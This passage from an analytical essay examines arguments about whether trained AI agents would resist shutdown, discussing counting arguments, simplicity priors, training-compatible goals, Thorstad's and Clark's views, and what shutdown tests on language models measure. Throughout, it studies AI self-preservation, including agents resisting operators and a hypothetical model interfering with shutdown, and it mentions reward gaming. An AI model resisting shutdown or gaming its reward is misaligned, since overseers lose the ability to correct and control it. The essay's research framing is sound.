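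This happens even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples, even though many bad networks nearby fitted the training data just as well.

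The experiments are about functions from inputs to answers, and a utility function is also a function, from outcomes to numbers. Under Gallow's assumption of independence, learning the utilities of some outcomes tells you nothing about the utilities of others. Similarly, a randomly chosen function's answers to the addition problems in the training set tell you nothing about its answers to other problems. If trained agents have utility functions, we should expect those functions to have patterns that carry over to new outcomes, as the answers of trained networks do. This is another reason to doubt independence and the figures that depend on counting survival outcomes.

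The failure of independence does not undermine pairwise equality, because the reverse of a pattern is also a pattern. But training does threaten pairwise equality. Developers who want a dry town reward an agent for keeping it dry, so they are much more likely to get an agent that wants the town dry than one that wants a flood. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the agent wants the station to keep pumping and thinks that otherwise it wants the station idle. If shutdown leaves the station idle and survival keeps it pumping, the agent is 90% likely to prefer survival. But if the agent has broken down and only a replacement can run the pumps, it is 90% likely to prefer shutdown. So whether a lopsided prior favours survival depends on the situation.

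### Can we repair the counting?

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the counting argument. The main correction is to count networks instead of functions. A network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and many lists can produce the same function. Simple functions correspond to more lists than complicated ones do, so if we count lists, we should expect networks to generalise after all.

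Another commenter said that counting and favoring simplicity amount to the same thing. Suppose a program is a string of ten bits. A rule that takes three bits to specify leaves seven bits free, so 128 strings contain it. A rule that takes nine bits leaves one bit free, so only two strings contain it. If all strings are equally likely, the simpler rule is 64 times as likely as the other.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked what the counting adds if we weight everything by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all the possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The number of wrong values doesn't matter, because most of them are very improbable. The sceptic is right that the conclusion depends mostly on the weights. The corrected argument may be sound, but it is now about which goals training favours.

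Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to put a prior on. They think that to talk about an AI system's goal is to describe patterns in its behaviour, so the behaviour comes first. For example, a hospital program might generate many plans for an operation, estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. If the program searches through more and more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit errors in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than ingenious ways to prevent lawsuits.

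The program contains something like a utility function, but we would be wrong to infer that it will protect itself to prevent lawsuits. If many trained systems are like this, a different prior won't solve the problem, because Gallow, Turner and Tarsney all begin with a utility function and derive the agent's choices from it. Their main results don't apply to systems that we can't usefully describe in this way.

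### Priors that favour simple goals

We can replace the symmetric prior with a *simplicity prior*, under which a utility function's probability halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. A rule like "the more water pumped, the better" has a short description because it depends only on how much water the station pumps, so it gives the same utility to every history with the same amount. Independent utilities require a separate number for every history, and a table of unrelated numbers has no short description. A simplicity prior therefore makes the utilities of similar outcomes correlated.

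This could restore a tendency to survive where independent utilities had removed it. Suppose the pumping agent first complies or resists, then presses button A or button B. If it resisted, button A runs the pumps and button B leaves them idle. If it complied, the operators have disconnected both buttons, so the station stays idle. There are four histories, two for each first move. If their utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the agent resists 50% of the time.

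Now suppose the agent cares about only one feature of the history. The observer thinks each of the three features below is equally likely to be that feature, and that the agent is equally likely to favor or oppose it.

| What the agent cares about | Best first move if it is for this | Best first move if it is against this |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | Resist | Comply |
| Pressing button A | Either | Either |
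| The pumps running | Resist | Either |

If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it resists about 58% of the time. Every utility function in the table has an equally likely mirror image, so pairwise equality still holds. The increase over 50% comes entirely from goals that concern the pumps. The agent has to resist to get the pumps running, but it can have an idle station whether it resists or complies. If the observer were certain that the agent cares only about the pumps, the probability of resistance would be 75%.

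The claim that simplicity priors favour survival in more realistic decisions is a conjecture. We chose the three features, and the length of a description depends on the language we use. In a language with a short word for being switched off and no word for pumps, goals about shutdown would be simpler than goals about the station. Some simple goals, such as changing the world as little as possible, may also give an agent little reason to survive.

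Even under a simplicity prior, a utility function and its reflection about zero differ in probability by at most a factor of 2^c, where c is a constant. This is because we can describe the reflection by taking the original description and adding an instruction to reverse the sign, which adds at most c bits whatever the function is. If c is 1, the agent prefers the first of any two plans with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, leaving ties aside. So pairwise equality may hold approximately if c is small, but if c is 10, the range is so wide that it is almost no use.

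Permutation invariance is a much worse approximation under a simplicity prior. To describe a swap of utilities between two histories, we usually have to specify which two. If there are 10^30 histories, specifying a typical one takes about 100 bits. Swapping two therefore adds about 200 bits to the description of a simple function and makes it roughly 2^200 times less probable. The theorem about orbits requires these swaps to leave the prior unchanged, so we can no longer use it to infer how likely the agent is to survive. If simplicity favours survival, it must be because simple goals tend to reward influence over the world, not because the agent survives in more histories.

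It is also unclear which kind of simplicity matters. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, the language must already give short descriptions to likely hypotheses. "Simple" is then just another word for "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to find out which goals are likely. The alternative is to study which functions neural network training favours. Belrose and Pope think the current evidence counts against scheming, but whether an agent schemes is a different question from whether it would openly prefer to stay switched on.

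### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model used by Turner and colleagues. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level are both compatible with this training. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

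In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent learns one of the compatible reward functions, and each is equally likely. It then finds itself in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One of its actions leads with certainty to a shutdown state, which it has also never visited. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cares enough about the future. Their proof concerns states that the agent can keep returning to if it stays on:

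1. Suppose shutdown is optimal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it could have collected the reward for one of the other states repeatedly. So the shutdown state must have the higher reward.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly if it stays on, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new reward function fits the training data as well as the old one did.

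If there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, by the same argument as in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about copies. A state counts towards n only if the agent's expected number of visits, after discounting later ones, is greater than 1. If the agent can move there immediately and stay forever, this number is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount rate γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.5 and the state is one step further away, the number is exactly 1, so the state does not count.

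(The final step of the proof also seems to need the new states to have been out of reach during training. Otherwise, a high reward in one of them could have given the agent a reason to behave differently in training.)

The assumption that rewards are never negative matters a great deal. Suppose there is one state other than shutdown, which the agent can visit ten times after discounting. We draw the rewards for the two states independently and uniformly from one of three ranges:

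| Range of rewards | Chance that the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 95% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% |
| −1 to 0 | 5% |

An agent that can expect only penalties has a reason to prefer shutdown, which ends them. Reflecting rewards about zero turns the top row into the bottom row, and the middle row is the symmetric case that Gallow has in mind. But if the agent can choose among three such states instead of one, it avoids shutdown about 87% of the time even in the symmetric case. So an agent with negative rewards may still tend to avoid shutdown because it has several states to choose from, although the proof no longer applies.

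The theorem is about trained agents, but in the theorem training has no influence on what these agents do in the new situation. Training restricts the rewards of states that the agent has visited. The new states can have any rewards, just as a function that fits 992 addition problems can give any answer to the others. We have already seen that networks don't treat new problems this way. CoinRun gives another reason to doubt the symmetric prior. According to a comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. An enormous number of stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes, and a uniform draw would almost always have picked one of them.

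Krakovna and Kramar describe their assumptions as simplifying and want to know how likely they are to hold. Their theorem is most useful as a reply to the view that good behaviour in training rules out resistance to shutdown. If we can't infer an agent's goals in new situations from its training, its good behaviour in training is no reassurance. But if its goals do carry over, we need to know how before we can say whether it would resist.

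### How bad do misaligned goals have to be?

Training may often fail to give agents the goals their developers intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that this wouldn't be enough to make them disempower humanity. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly a threat. A dangerous system's goals would have to be much further from what we want. For example, it might care far too little about some ways of disempowering people (*catastrophic underweighting*), or value its other goals so highly that it could achieve enough of them to outweigh the harm (*rapid swamping*).

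Thorstad thinks the known failures fall well short of this. One agent learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Another, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. He expects such errors to become rarer as more capable systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

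A refusal like this is some evidence that a language model understands which goals people would find monstrous. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act as an agent, because describing the right choice in a conversation is different from making it when something is at stake. His expectation that errors will become rarer concerns future training, so the examples can't establish it.

The argument also has less force against self-preservation than against seizing power. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent might similarly decline to take over the world, but avoiding a single shutdown may require much less of the agent. In the original pumping example, the agent prefers survival by 5.5. It complies if it also assigns a value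 of 6 to obeying its operators but resists if it assigns a value of 5, and it doesn't need to be willing to disempower anyone in either case.

### A reply that avoids the prior

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow without assuming any distribution over goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, shutting the agent down early makes the goal harder to achieve. Clark argues that this follows from what such a goal is, regardless of how common it would be in a random draw. The argument covers agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in letting humans correct them. He accepts that agents uncertain about their goal may, under certain conditions, do better to let humans overrule them.

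This gives agents with such goals a reason to avoid shutdown, but we still need a prior. Gallow's space of utility functions also contains goals that the agent could achieve just as well, or better, after it is gone. To predict whether an agent will resist, we have to know how likely it is to have a goal that requires its continued operation. Real agents may well be likely to have one, since developers usually train them to carry out tasks, but then the prediction depends on a fact about developers. Clark also concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size, since the agent might have to give up too much to avoid being shut down.

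### What shutdown tests measure

Tests on language models can provide evidence about trained agents that a symmetry assumption cannot. Suppose researchers give a model a task, tell it that they are about to shut it down, and find that it interferes in 30 runs out of 100. This is evidence of how that model tends to behave in that setting, and changing the instructions can help show whether it was trying to finish the task or had misunderstood what the researchers wanted. It is harder to tell whether the model has anything like a utility function that counts shutdown as a loss, and Clark regards this as an open question for the most advanced systems. The 100 runs are repeated trials of one trained model, not 100 utility functions drawn from a prior. Even if every existing model interfered every time, Gallow's Proposition 3 would still be true, because it is only a claim about what follows if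 the prior meets his conditions. Such a result would instead be evidence that training produces agents whose preferences about shutdown are not symmetric.
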